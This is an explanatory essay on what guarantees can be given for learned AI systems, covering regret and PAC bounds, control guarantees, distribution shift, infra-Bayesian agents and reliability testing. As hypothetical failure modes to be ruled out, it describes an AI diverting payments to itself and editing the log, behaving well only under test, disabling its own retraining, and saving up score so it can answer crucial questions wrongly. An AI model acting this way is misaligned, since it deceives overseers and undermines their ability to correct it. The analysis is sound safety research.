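# What guarantees can be offered for the behaviour of learned AI systems?

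## What a guarantee about a learned system says

A learned AI system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data or rewards rather than from rules written by a programmer. Examples include spam filters, image classifiers and the large language models behind chatbots. Developers choose the layout of a network, the training data and a loss, which is a number that scores how bad each output is. A training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the average loss over the training examples. Once training stops, the weights determine how the system will respond to every possible input. But nobody has a readable description of those responses, and the only general way to find out how the system responds to a given input is to run it.

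A programmer who writes a routine to compute income tax starts from a written rule and can often argue from the code that the routine follows it for every income. The routine can still surprise its makers, but a bug in it is a departure from the written rule. Developers of a learned system have no such rule to check it against. They know what they wanted on the training examples and can measure how often they got it. For everything else, they depend on the system carrying the pattern over to inputs that nobody tried.

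*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the word "accidents" for unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from the poor design of AI systems. A guarantee is a promise that some of this behaviour will not occur, or that it will occur no more often than a stated limit.

### What a guarantee has to name

"This model is safe" is too vague to be right or wrong. A guarantee has to specify five things: the system, the inputs, the failure, the probability and the assumptions. A scenario in the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* contains all five. The Center, a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety, imagines a powerful engineering assistant M that takes a project description x and suggests an action M(x). The descriptions come from a distribution D, which gives each possible description a probability. A detector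 C returns 1 if an action would cause large-scale harm and 0 if not. The quantity of interest is the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x comes from D.

Each symbol can be defined in more than one way. M could be the bare network, or the network plus a filter that blocks harmful actions. Here M is the network alone, because the scenario assumes that running C on every action after training would cost too much. If a company could afford the filter and used it, its guarantee would cover a different system. D could describe requests from ordinary engineers or from a red team (a group that attacks a system to find its faults), and the same M will probably fail far more often on the red team's requests. Chance also has sources other than D. Many systems choose their outputs partly at random, and some theorems concern the probability that a training run turns out well, which is a fact about the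 training procedure and only indirectly about the system it produced.

C is arguably the hardest part to define. The Center calls a behaviour catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. It concedes that it does not yet know how to build a detector that has a reasonable chance of catching all such behaviour but that a useful assistant would almost never trigger. A tiny probability that C returns 1 is reassuring only to the extent that C reliably detects catastrophic behaviour.

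The assumptions behind a guarantee are the easiest part to overlook. Taylor et al. (2016), who had in mind systems much more capable than those of their day, considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system not knowing a fact it could discover, or not thinking of a particular strategy. A guarantee that rests on such an assumption may hold at release but fail later, when a more capable version of the system discovers the fact.

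### Four forms of promise

With these symbols in hand, most promises about learned systems take one of four forms, which run roughly from weak to strong.

1. Low average loss: the mean of L(M(x)), for x from D, is at most some small number, where L is the loss.
2. Rare failure: the probability that C(M(x)) = 1, for x from D, is at most ε (epsilon, a small number such as one in a million).
3. No failure on a bounded set: C(M(x)) = 0 for every x in a stated set S.
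4. No failure on any input: C(M(x)) = 0 for every x whatsoever.

If the loss L equals 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else, the average loss is the probability of failure. In practice the two differ because developers train on a loss that mixes trivial faults with grave ones. Suppose that L is never negative and that every catastrophe scores at least K. Then, by Markov's inequality, the probability of catastrophe is at most the average loss divided by K. With an average loss of 0.01, that limit is one in a hundred if K is 1. If a developer set K to a million and the average loss stayed at 0.01, the limit would be one in a hundred million. But the developer has to measure that average, and a sample of ten thousand inputs will almost certainly contain no event that rare. The measured average will therefore look the same whether the true rate is one in a hundred million or zero. This is why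 the Alignment Research Center warns that training for average performance can fail to control rare and harmful events.

A promise about a bounded set S involves no probability or distribution. Even a finite S can be far too large to check one input at a time. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, for example, there are 10^400 different instructions of exactly 200 characters. So the promise needs an argument that covers many inputs at once. Shrinking S is tempting because it makes this argument easier, but it also makes the promise cover less. A proof that a classifier correctly labels every image within a barely visible change of one photograph is a real guarantee, but it leaves out nearly all the images the classifier will be given.

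The promise to avoid failure on every input looks hopeless if "failure" means any mistake. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, has said that he does not expect any learner to approximate its target well over all possible inputs. He thinks the promise may be within reach when the failure is narrow and a system can avoid it by a wide margin, just as a cautious driver who never learns to park neatly can still stay well away from cliffs. Taylor et al. discuss a variant with a time clause: "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes". They grant that this may seem extreme by the standards of ordinary machine learning. This version allows errors while the system is still learning, so it does not protect against an early error that cannot be undone.

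Which form of guarantee a user needs depends on how much harm a failure would do. A system that fails once in 100,000 decisions will, on average, fail ten times in a million. If it corrects typing errors, someone can fix the ten bad corrections afterwards, but if it releases large payments that no bank can recall, even one failure is probably too many. Assuming that failures are independent, the chance of making a million payments without a failure is (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Raising that chance to 99 per cent would require a failure rate of about one in 100 million, a thousand times lower.

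Assuming that errors are independent is optimistic here. Suppose the system makes a million payments a month. In 99 months out of 100 it makes no mistakes, but in the remaining month an unfamiliar invoice format leads to a thousand wrong payments. The average is still ten wrong payments a month, but the company may not survive the bad month. The usual remedy for scattered errors is to have several systems vote. If three systems had independent error rates of 1 in 100,000, the majority would be wrong at most about three times in ten billion. But three copies of one system are likely to misread the same invoice in the same way, and then the majority would be wrong too.

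### Christiano's two guarantees

A system that never outputs anything satisfies every guarantee of the "no failure" kind, so a worst-case guarantee is of little use without a guarantee of competence. Christiano explicitly paired the two in a 2018 post, "Two guarantees", where he wrote that AI alignment research should at least produce an AI that satisfies both a performance guarantee and a control guarantee. The performance guarantee is that the system behaves well on average. The control guarantee is that, on any input, the system never works against its overseers, the people or AI systems (or combinations of them) that judge its behaviour during training. In terms of the four forms, he asks for low average loss on everything and no failures of one narrow class on any input. He hoped to establish both guarantees by induction along a chain of ever stronger systems.

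*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, says that under this division of labour an assistant may get the details of its users' values wrong as long as it causes no major catastrophe. It argues that catastrophes such as nuclear war are obvious, so overseers would clearly disapprove of actions that lead to them, and a system can learn that much without a fine grasp of human values. The FAQ also considers the objection that many subtle mistakes might add up to a catastrophe. It replies that human mistakes might do so too, and that the aim is only an assistant that doesn't *try* to cause one.

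That answer narrows the guarantee considerably. The control guarantee concerns what the system is trying to achieve, so a loyal assistant that helps its users into a disaster through an honest mistake has not broken it. According to the FAQ, the programme likewise does not aim to make AI systems prevent nuclear wars or evil dictatorships by themselves. Christiano does want the system to remain corrigible under all conditions, meaning that it keeps its overseers informed and accepts correction from them.

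One difficulty with the performance half is choosing the unit to average over. An average scores each output separately, but the value of one output can depend on the others. A single wrong character can stop a computer program from running, and a second such error then does almost no further harm. An average over characters doesn't reflect this, and an average over whole programs reflects it only if someone can judge whole programs. Christiano would leave such cases to the overseer, who can penalise the first mistake according to the harm it will do later. This seems workable for a fifty-line program, but in a year-long project it relies heavily on the overseer's foresight.

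### Malign and benign failures

The control guarantee covers only some failures. Christiano divides failures into benign and malign. In a benign failure, the system performs badly in a situation it does not know how to handle. It may behave erratically or serve an outside attacker who has found a weak spot. In a malign failure, the system competently pursues an end that its users oppose. A payment system that misreads a new invoice format and pays the wrong supplier has failed benignly, whereas routing money to an account it controls and then editing the log would be a malign failure.

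Christiano asks for a worst-case guarantee only against malign failures, partly because of the harm they do. He compares benign failures to weaknesses in physical or computer security, which create openings for damage but do not push events steadily in any one direction. Malign failures consistently favour the system's goals at the expense of what people want, and he considers them an existential risk even in a world with no other dangerous technology. He also doubts that anyone could eliminate benign failures in the worst case, because there will always be more unfamiliar situations. Never acting against the overseers is a much simpler property, and he hopes that a system can have it on every input without losing much of its ability to do the work.

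The Alignment Research Center also argues that catastrophic actions are so complex that an AI system will not take one at random, and that a system that sometimes chooses such an action deliberately will take it far more often than a system that never does. The argument is convincing for the Center's own example, an assistant that proposes a doomsday device. It is weaker for payments, where one misplaced digit can be catastrophic. Christiano accepts that benign failures can be as dangerous as human incompetence when the stakes are high. The control guarantee therefore does not help the owner of the payment system who fears misread invoices. That owner needs a lower failure rate, or lower stakes through measures such as a cap on each payment or a delay during which a person can cancel it.

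The line between the two kinds is not always sharp. Suppose that a system first predicts what its user wants and then searches all available strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, that looks like an ordinary mistake, but the search will apply the system's full ability to the wrong target, and the outcome will be malign in every respect except its origin. Christiano, who raises this case himself, hopes that training for corrigibility instead of the best possible outcome will make the line clearer, but he calls that hope highly speculative.

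### Distribution shift

Guarantees about averages and failure rates hold for a particular distribution D, but the distribution of real inputs changes. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs developers used to train or test a system and the inputs it receives later. In 2018 Zech and colleagues reported that neural networks trained to detect pneumonia on one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on new X-rays from the first, although the networks themselves had not changed.

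The larger a shift in the input distribution, the more it can raise the failure probability. Suppose the failure probability under D is at most ε, and no input is more than k times as likely under the new distribution as it was under D. Then the new failure probability is at most kε, because the probability of each failing input has grown by at most a factor of k. For example, suppose a certain invoice format makes the payment system fail, and a large supplier's software change takes that format from one invoice in ten million to one in a thousand. Then k must be at least 10,000, and failures from that format become 10,000 times as frequent. If the format never occurred under D, no finite k exists, and the old guarantee puts no limit on the new failure rate. A guarantee about every input in a set S still holds after any shift that stays inside S, and a guarantee about every possible input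 holds after any shift, which is a large part of its appeal.

When mistakes do little harm, the natural response to a shift in the data is to retrain on the new inputs. Christiano argued in *Online guarantees and AI control* (2015) that assumptions about the distribution of the data are hard to work with in safety arguments. He preferred "online" guarantees, which make no such assumptions. They limit a learner's regret, which is the gap between its total score and that of the best member of a comparison class on the same sequence of inputs. Such a guarantee still allows some mistakes after each shift, before the learner catches up. Retraining cannot fix a failure in which the system disables the retraining process.

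Attackers can cause a shift by searching for harmful inputs with more resources than the developers spent on their own search. The system can also cause one, in effect, if it can tell a test from real use and behaves well only in the test. *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls a closely related difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes" and treats it as the most fundamental one in controlling what AI systems aim at. Developers want an AI to reject a catastrophic option when it really has one, but they cannot safely test this by giving it a real one. They have to test on imitations, so some shift between the test and the case that matters is unavoidable.

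### Evidence for a promise

Assurance is the evidence and argument that give someone good reason to rely on a promise. It can come from theorems about learning, counts of failures in tests and in use, deliberate searches for inputs that cause failure, mathematical proofs about a finished network, and inspection of the network's internal workings. Results from one source can be used in another. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, for instance, describes a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, using an estimator that remains reliable under adversarial pressure, and to train the model until that estimate is acceptably small.

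## Proofs about average performance

Learning theory, the mathematical study of how programs improve with examples, provides proofs that a learned system will do well on average. The simplest covers batch learning, in which developers train a system on a fixed sample and then release it unchanged.

### Learning from a fixed sample

Suppose a developer will choose one rule from a finite set H, called a hypothesis class. Each rule has a true error, the probability that it gives a wrong answer on an input from D. It also has a measured error, its share of wrong answers on n labelled examples drawn independently from D. For a single rule chosen before the examples are drawn, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the two errors differ by more than ε at 2e^(−2nε²).

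The developer, however, looks at the sample first and then picks the rule that did best on it, and in a large set some rules will do well by luck. So the proof has to cover every rule at once. The chance that at least one rule has a misleading measured error is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is 2|H|e^(−2nε²). If the developer will tolerate a probability δ (delta) of drawing a misleading sample, solving for n gives

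n ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²).

The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the full proof. For example, twenty yes-or-no design choices produce 2^20 rules, a little over a million. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the logarithm is about 17.55 and n is 3,511. With that many examples, the measured errors of all the rules are within five percentage points of their true errors in at least 95% of samples. The rule with the lowest measured error is then at most ten points worse than the best rule in H. Doubling the number of rules adds only about 139 examples, while halving ε quadruples the number needed.

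A neural network's weights can take a continuous range of values, but a computer stores each one in a fixed number of bits. At 64 bits per weight, a network with d weights can represent at most 2^(64d) rules. For a billion weights and the same ε and δ, the formula requires roughly nine trillion labelled examples, and few tasks have that many. Measuring rare failures also takes many examples. Even with only 2^20 rules, the formula requires nine trillion examples to estimate every rule's error rate to within one in a million. If the chosen rule makes no mistakes on the sample, a sharper bound applies, and about 17 million examples are enough.

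The argument assumes that later inputs come from the same D as the sample. The pneumonia networks that did worse at new hospitals could have met the bound at the original hospital. *Understanding Machine Learning* also has a version in which every example comes from a different distribution, but that bound applies to the average of the past distributions and doesn't limit errors under the next one. A developer also needs H, because for any learner that sees labels for fewer than half the possible inputs, there is a yes-or-no task that some rule performs perfectly but on which the learner has at least a one in seven chance of an error rate of an eighth or more.

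### Learning while in use

Online learning drops the assumption about D. In each round the learner receives an input, makes a prediction, sees the right answer and incurs a loss for any mistake. The inputs and answers can form any sequence, including one chosen by an opponent who knows the learner's method. No method can guarantee few mistakes under those conditions, because the opponent could declare every prediction wrong. The theorems therefore bound regret relative to the best predictor in H.

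Even low regret is possible only if the learner chooses at random and the opponent must commit to an answer before seeing the result of that choice. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that without this condition, low regret is impossible even when the learner is compared with only two rules, one that always answers 0 and one that always answers 1. An opponent who waits for each prediction and then announces the opposite can make the learner wrong in all T rounds. One of the two fixed rules is wrong at most T/2 times, so the regret is at least T/2.

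With this change, a simple method works. Every rule starts with the same weight. In each round the learner picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows it. It then shrinks the weights of the rules that did badly. The expected regret is at most √(2T ln|H|). For a million rules, that is at most about 530 extra mistakes after 10,000 rounds, or 5.3 per cent of the rounds, and about 5,300 after a million rounds, or half a per cent. The bound grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the bound on average regret per round goes to zero.

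If some rule in H is perfect, the learner can do much better by taking a majority vote of the rules that have not yet made a mistake. Each wrong vote eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so with a million rules, the learner makes at most 20 mistakes on any sequence, however long. But the proof does not limit when the mistakes happen.

For systems with continuous weights, the standard result concerns online gradient descent, which moves the weights a small step after each round in the direction that reduces that round's loss. Its regret over T rounds is at most BG√T, where B limits the size of the weight vector and G limits how steeply the loss can change. The proof assumes that the loss is convex, meaning that its graph never dips below any of its tangents. Let w* be the best fixed weights and η the step size. Whenever the current weights do worse than w*, the downhill direction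 points at least partly towards w* because the loss is convex. In each round, the squared distance to w* falls by at least 2η times the excess loss, minus η²G² for overshooting. Since the distance starts at no more than B and cannot fall below zero, the regret is at most B²/(2η) + ηTG²/2. Setting η = B/(G√T) gives BG√T.

The loss of a neural network is not a convex function of its weights, so the downhill direction may lead away from the best weights, and the proof fails at its first step. Christiano accepts this but argues that a similar bound should still hold. He reasons that if training cannot find the best weights, this handicaps an aligned model (one that does what its users want) as much as an unaligned one, so the relevant comparison is with the best model that training can reach. He adds that any satisfactory alignment method must already explain why an aligned model is not much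 harder to find than an unaligned one of similar ability, and that this is basically what the regret bound requires. He calls his argument heuristic and says he would revise it if experiments contradicted it. It is a reasonable bet, but it makes the bound depend on a problem that alignment research has not yet solved.

### Low stakes

Christiano uses this kind of bound to isolate one part of the safety problem. In a low-stakes setting, no small group of decisions matters much, so only average behaviour over long periods is important. Developers can train on decisions as they arise and retrain as the inputs shift, without having to anticipate difficult ones. The main remaining task is to find a good training objective.

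The formal version concerns a system that makes T decisions in a row. U[t](y) is the expected utility, a measure of how well things turn out, if the system gives output y at step t and an aligned system makes every later decision. The symbol ρ (rho) is the most that a single output can change this utility. Retraining has a latency of k steps, which means developers can train on everything up to step t before the system makes its decision at step t + k. The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would achieve, where O(x) means at most a constant multiple of x.

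The argument uses a thought experiment that is easiest to follow when k is 1. An aligned model is due to make all T decisions, and people hand them over to the actual system one at a time, starting with the first. The expected utility is that of an aligned model before the handover and that of the actual system once it is complete. The total loss is the sum of the losses from the T handovers, and the loss at step t is U[t](y*) − U[t](y), where y* is the aligned model's output and y is the system's. That sum is also the regret of an online learner whose score in round t is U[t]. No term exceeds ρ, so with a convex loss and a fixed aligned model to compare against, gradient descent would keep the sum to about ρ√T. Christiano thinks the case of larger k is basically the same.

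Suppose a payment system caps the harm from any decision at $10, retraining takes 100 decisions, and the hidden constant is 1. Over a million decisions, the bound is 10 × 100 × 1,000, or $1 million, which is $1 per decision. The worst possible total is $10 million. After 100 million decisions, the bound falls to ten cents per decision. But if retraining takes 1,000 decisions instead of 100, the bound for the first million is $10 million, the same as the worst possible total, so it guarantees nothing.

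Without the cap, one payment can lose $50 million that no bank can recall. The bound for a million decisions rises to $5 trillion, which allows 100,000 such losses. A company with $20 million in reserve goes bankrupt at the first one, before the system can make the later decisions on which it would have done better. The company would have to survive about 25 billion billion decisions for the bound to fall back to a dollar per decision. This is why Christiano calls the bound meaningful only when ρk, the total damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. He also requires that no AI system in the world be able to corrupt the training process quickly or seize control from people.

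The latency matters for a second reason. Some answers take years to arrive, and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016) shows that if delays can grow without limit, even an optimal predictor may have an average regret that never goes to zero. For example, suppose that questions come in blocks, each nine times as long as all the earlier ones together. One coin toss settles every question in a block, and the answers arrive only when the block ends. A predictor can do no better than assign 50 per cent throughout, but at the end of every block, either "always heads" or "always tails" has been right at least 90 per cent of the time. The best predictor therefore has high average regret relative to a rule that got lucky. Christiano likewise admits that nobody can compute the true utilities U[t], and he would settle for doing as well as the aligned model in expectation,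 given what people know at the time.

A low-stakes world can still be unsafe. Christiano describes a society with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in thousands of small pieces spread over thousands of days. If people cannot understand what each piece does, things can still go very wrong even though no single decision matters much. Gradient descent reduces whatever loss it is given, so the regret bound does not help if that loss does not measure the harm.

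### The predictor that saves up credit

Regret bounds also have a weakness that appears even when no single payoff is large. A bound limits only the total score, so a system can offset bad answers in one place with unusually good answers elsewhere. Christiano's counterexample in *Online guarantees and AI control* is a predictor that does at least as well as any strategy a human could carry out. Nothing else is known about it, so for safety purposes it might behave like an adversary. It is also far better than people at predicting some trivial detail that looks random to them. It gains a point over human strategies each time it predicts this detail correctly, and can then lose that point by giving a completely wrong answer when someone relies on it for an important decision, while still satisfying the bound.

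Suppose the predictor answers 10,000 questions, of which 9,900 ask for the last digit of a sensor reading and 100 ask whether a drug is safe. A person guesses a tenth of the digits correctly and judges 90 of the drugs correctly, for a total of 1,080 right answers. The predictor gets a fifth of the digits right and every drug wrong, for a total of 1,980. Because it gets 900 more answers right than the person, its regret is negative and it meets the guarantee, even though anyone who followed its advice about drugs would be wrong every time.

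Christiano considers this very unnatural behaviour for a predictor and thinks designers should not have to plan for it, but he points out that the guarantee is too weak to exclude it. He therefore enlarges the comparison class, requiring the predictor also to do as well as any simple modification of itself, such as a person who can consult it or a linear predictor that takes its outputs as an extra feature. In the example, a person could copy its digits, ignore its answers about drugs, and get 2,070 answers right. The predictor has a regret of 90 relative to that person, so a tight enough bound would rule out its behaviour.

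The bound would have to be very tight, though. A bound of √T allows a regret of 100 when T is 10,000, which is enough to allow all 90 of the lost answers. A system might also not use all the regret it is allowed, and the researcher Wei Dai later disputed with Christiano over what it might do with the rest. Christiano called the repair "an unsatisfying approach, to say the least". It works best when there are many important questions, which is usually not true of the questions that worry people most.

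Online guarantees are also limited by their need for feedback. If developers train a system on questions they can answer and then ask it questions they cannot, no regret bound applies, because nobody can give it the right answers afterwards. Many rules fit the training answers, including "say what the developers would say". Christiano doubts that anyone can state a sufficient condition for the system to pick the right rule without making unappealing assumptions.

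### Many requirements in place of one average

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, October 2026) proposes a framework relevant to both problems. Its starting example is self-driving cars, which are often trained to imitate human drivers. A model can improve its average imitation score by copying routine driving more closely while getting worse at avoiding rare hazards, so engineers write many separate requirements. The framework, called Aligned-PAC learning, defines each requirement by a loss, a distribution of inputs and a threshold for the acceptable average loss. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for batch guarantees with an ε and a δ.) The aim is to minimise the probability that the system violates a requirement drawn from a distribution of requirements.

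With thresholds, a system gets no credit for exceeding a requirement, so extra accuracy on sensor digits could no longer offset wrong answers about drugs. A requirement about hazards can also have its own distribution, made up entirely of hazards, however rare they are on ordinary roads.

The strongest results concern testing a finished system on fresh requirements. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and testers draw 120 requirements at random and try 35 examples of each, 4,200 in all. A system that violates more than 5 per cent of all requirements by more than 0.1 has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing every test. To estimate to within ε how much worse a system does on all requirements than on those used in training, testers need on the order of 1/ε² fresh requirements and as many examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also prove that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from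 a constant factor. These results hold for neural networks of any size because they do not depend on H, but they require developers to finalise the system before the test. If developers use the test results to change the system, they need new requirements or a new analysis.

The theorem about training relies on much stronger assumptions. One is that a single model could meet almost every requirement by a margin. Another is that ordinary training comes close to the best available model for any weighting of the requirements. The method trains a model, gives more weight to the requirements that model fails, trains another, and continues. It keeps all the models and picks one at random for each task. With 100 requirements, an effective margin of 0.1 and δ at 0.05, the stated bound is about 24,000 rounds of training. The guarantee covers the average loss over the random pick, so an individual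 model could still be dangerous.

The main open question is how many training requirements a system must satisfy before it is likely to satisfy others it has not seen. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do not answer this in general, and they note that even for ordinary learning the available bounds are often too loose to explain how well neural networks perform. It is also unclear who should write the requirements. An AI system could generate them, but it might overlook the same problems as the system under test. The guarantee also covers only average performance, so a system that violates 1 per cent of the requirements would usually count as a success, even if one of those is the requirement not to cause a disaster.

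### Taking the worst member of a set

Another approach drops the assumption that a single distribution describes the world. A standard Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses about its environment and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. Its strongest guarantees require one of the hypotheses to be true. This can't be expected in the real world, because a true hypothesis would have to completely describe the world, including the computer that the learner runs on and people and other machines at least as complicated.

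Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, lets a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. This set, called a credal set, is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. A hypothesis can therefore be definite about some things and leave others completely open. The learner scores each action by its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set, then takes the action with the highest score. In the full theory, the learner also keeps a record of value that past observations have settled, so that a plan chosen in advance still looks best when new evidence arrives.

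Regret needs a new definition in this setting. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) defines it as the gap in performance between the learner and a rival that knows the true set but not which member an adversary will pick. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) seeks algorithms whose expected regret, in this sense, stays below a proven limit for every hypothesis in a class. A bandit is a decision problem modelled on a row of slot machines, in which the learner pulls one arm per round and sees only that arm's reward.

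Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agents of this type for small problems. In one test, the chance of a reward is between 0.3 and 0.7 on the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 on the second, and an unknown process resets both chances at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees it an average reward of at least 0.4. It does this even if the first arm has been giving more rewards, because an adversary could be using those rewards to lure it. A Bayesian agent may choose either arm, depending on its initial beliefs. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the Bayesian agents in the test began certain of one extreme case. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that began by treating all the permitted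 cases as equally likely would also choose the second arm.

Their second test included a trap. One arm gave a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, but in "risky" worlds the better arm occasionally deducted 1,000 points. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 0.04. A Bayesian agent that began with the correct figure did equally well. One that initially believed only 1 per cent were risky had a catastrophe rate of 0.65, and its median regret was about 610, against 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

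This protection greatly increased regret where it was not needed. When only 1 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 39.6, about a hundred times that of a Bayesian agent with correct beliefs. The arms differ by 0.4 per pull in a safe world, so this regret is equivalent to 99 pulls of the worse arm. The infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes there, while the Bayesian had a rate of 0.015. Whether avoiding those catastrophes justifies the extra regret depends on how bad a catastrophe is, and a score of −1,000 is only a stand-in for one. The agents' regret still grew in proportion to time, and the programs handled only a handful of hypotheses and no problems in which one step changes the next. Even in the risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 0.04, because it started without information about which arm held the trap and could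 get it only by pulling.

### Actions that cannot be undone

That difficulty affects every agent that learns by trial and error. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates it with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it cannot tell in advance which is which. If the rewards are 1 and 0 per step, then in at least one of the two possible worlds the agent's first choice is wrong with probability at least a half, so its expected regret over T steps is at least T/2. More data cannot help, because the agent has to make the one choice that matters before it gets any data.

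The usual theorems avoid this problem through their assumptions. Some assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, and others that someone resets it to the start at regular intervals. Many definitions of regret also avoid the problem, by comparing the agent with the best rule on the same sequence of situations that the agent met. An agent that has fallen into Hell then counts as a success, because every action there is equally bad and no rule could do better from that point. Christiano's low-stakes definition does count the future value that each decision destroys, but it includes this loss in ρ, which makes the bound useless.

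Small risks also add up over many steps. Suppose an agent runs for T steps with a 1/√T risk of catastrophe at each. Its average risk goes to zero as T grows, which satisfies the usual regret bounds, but over a million steps the expected number of catastrophes is a thousand. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) sets a stricter standard. It measures performance by the product of the chances of surviving each step, and requires the total regret, not just the average, to go to zero.

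An agent cannot avoid catastrophe alone, so it is allowed to ask a mentor what to do. It has been proved that, in general, an agent that asks less and less often is still almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The problem becomes solvable under two further conditions. First, advice for one situation must be nearly as good in similar situations, with a limit on how fast it gets worse as the situations become less alike. Second, the mentor's way of acting must belong to a known class that an online learner could master if no mistake were fatal. The agent can then ask when a situation is unlike those it has asked about before. Over time, both its extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking go to zero.

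Kosoy proved an earlier result of this kind in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), for a finite number of possible environments, each with finitely many states. The proof assumes an adviser who never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best action. The 2025 paper extends the idea to environments with infinitely many states, where the agent has to earn high rewards as well as survive. Plaut and colleagues believe theirs may be the first formal proof that an agent can do both in an unknown, high-stakes environment while gradually becoming self-sufficient.

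This guarantee can require an enormous amount of experience. The regret bound grows as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions in which situations can differ. With ten dimensions, cutting the bound on average regret to a tenth takes 10^22 times as many steps, and describing a hospital patient or a busy road takes far more than ten dimensions. Regret is also measured against the mentor, so an agent that takes a fatal action incurs no regret if the mentor would have taken it too.

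## Counting failures in tests and in use

The most direct evidence about a finished system is a record of trials. Testers run the system on n inputs, count the failures and estimate how often it will fail later. They need inputs that resemble real use and a reliable way to recognise a failure, but they don't need a theory of how training works or access to the network's weights.

### What a clean record proves

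Suppose every test has the same chance p of failing and the results are independent. Then the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A clean record would be surprising if p were large, so testers can reject every p for which this chance is below 5 per cent. The largest p they cannot reject satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

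Ten thousand clean tests therefore give a bound of 0.03 per cent, which still allows 300 failures a day at a million uses a day. Testers need three million clean tests to bring the bound down to one failure a day. Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra tests. The bound is 4.6/n at 99 per cent confidence and 6.9/n at 99.9 per cent, so 2.3 times as many tests cut the risk of being misled from one in 20 to one in 1,000 with the same bound. A single failure during testing raises the 95 per cent bound only to about 4.7/n.

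The 95 per cent describes the test procedure. Among systems that fail more often than the bound of 3/n, at most one in 20 would pass all n tests. This does not mean that a system that passed has a 95 per cent chance of being under the bound. If nearly all the systems submitted were over the bound, most of those that passed could be over it too.

An owner usually cares about the chance of any failure over the system's working life. If the system will make N decisions, that chance is at most Np. To keep it below 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence in the bound on p, 3N/n must be at most 0.01, so the owner needs 300 tests without a failure for every decision in real use. A company whose system releases one large, irrecoverable payment a day for ten years needs about 1.1 million tests, which a computer may well be able to run. If the system releases a million such payments a day, the company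 needs 300 million tests to cover a single day.

### A billion hours without a failure

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), Butler and Finelli applied this kind of arithmetic to software that controls aircraft, nuclear reactors and industrial plants. Designers of such systems traditionally aimed for a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion, for missions of one to ten hours. If the target is one failure in a billion hours, a unit that only just met it would run for about 114,000 years, on average, before it failed. By the rule of three, testers would need about 342,000 years without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the unit met the target.

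In their own example, Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, set a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for one failure is then 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years for one unit, 114,155 years for ten units and 114 years for 10,000. Even then, one failure would be too few for a precise estimate.

Developers can also test a program until it fails, fix the fault and start again. A "reliability growth model" then fits a curve to the falling failure rate and extends it. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to 0.077 per cent over six versions. Butler and Finelli's longer paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, extends that program's curve to the strict target, assuming ten inputs a second. Even if the curve is right, the method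 fails, because the developers would have to remove 23 bugs and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Repairing a program also weakens the evidence from earlier tests, because the repaired program is not the one that passed them. This is a bigger problem for learned systems. A programmer can often argue that a fix to one routine doesn't affect the others, but retraining adjusts weights that may affect the response to any input. Strictly, a developer who retrains after a failure should start the count again.

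A short test may cover a lifetime of decisions if a system receives few inputs in use and testers can try each one quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, Butler and Finelli calculate an expected test time of 1.32 years for the same target. They thought this would be little help for flight control, which needs ten or more inputs a second. It may suit an AI system that approves a few irreversible actions a day, although somebody still has to judge whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

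### Running many copies

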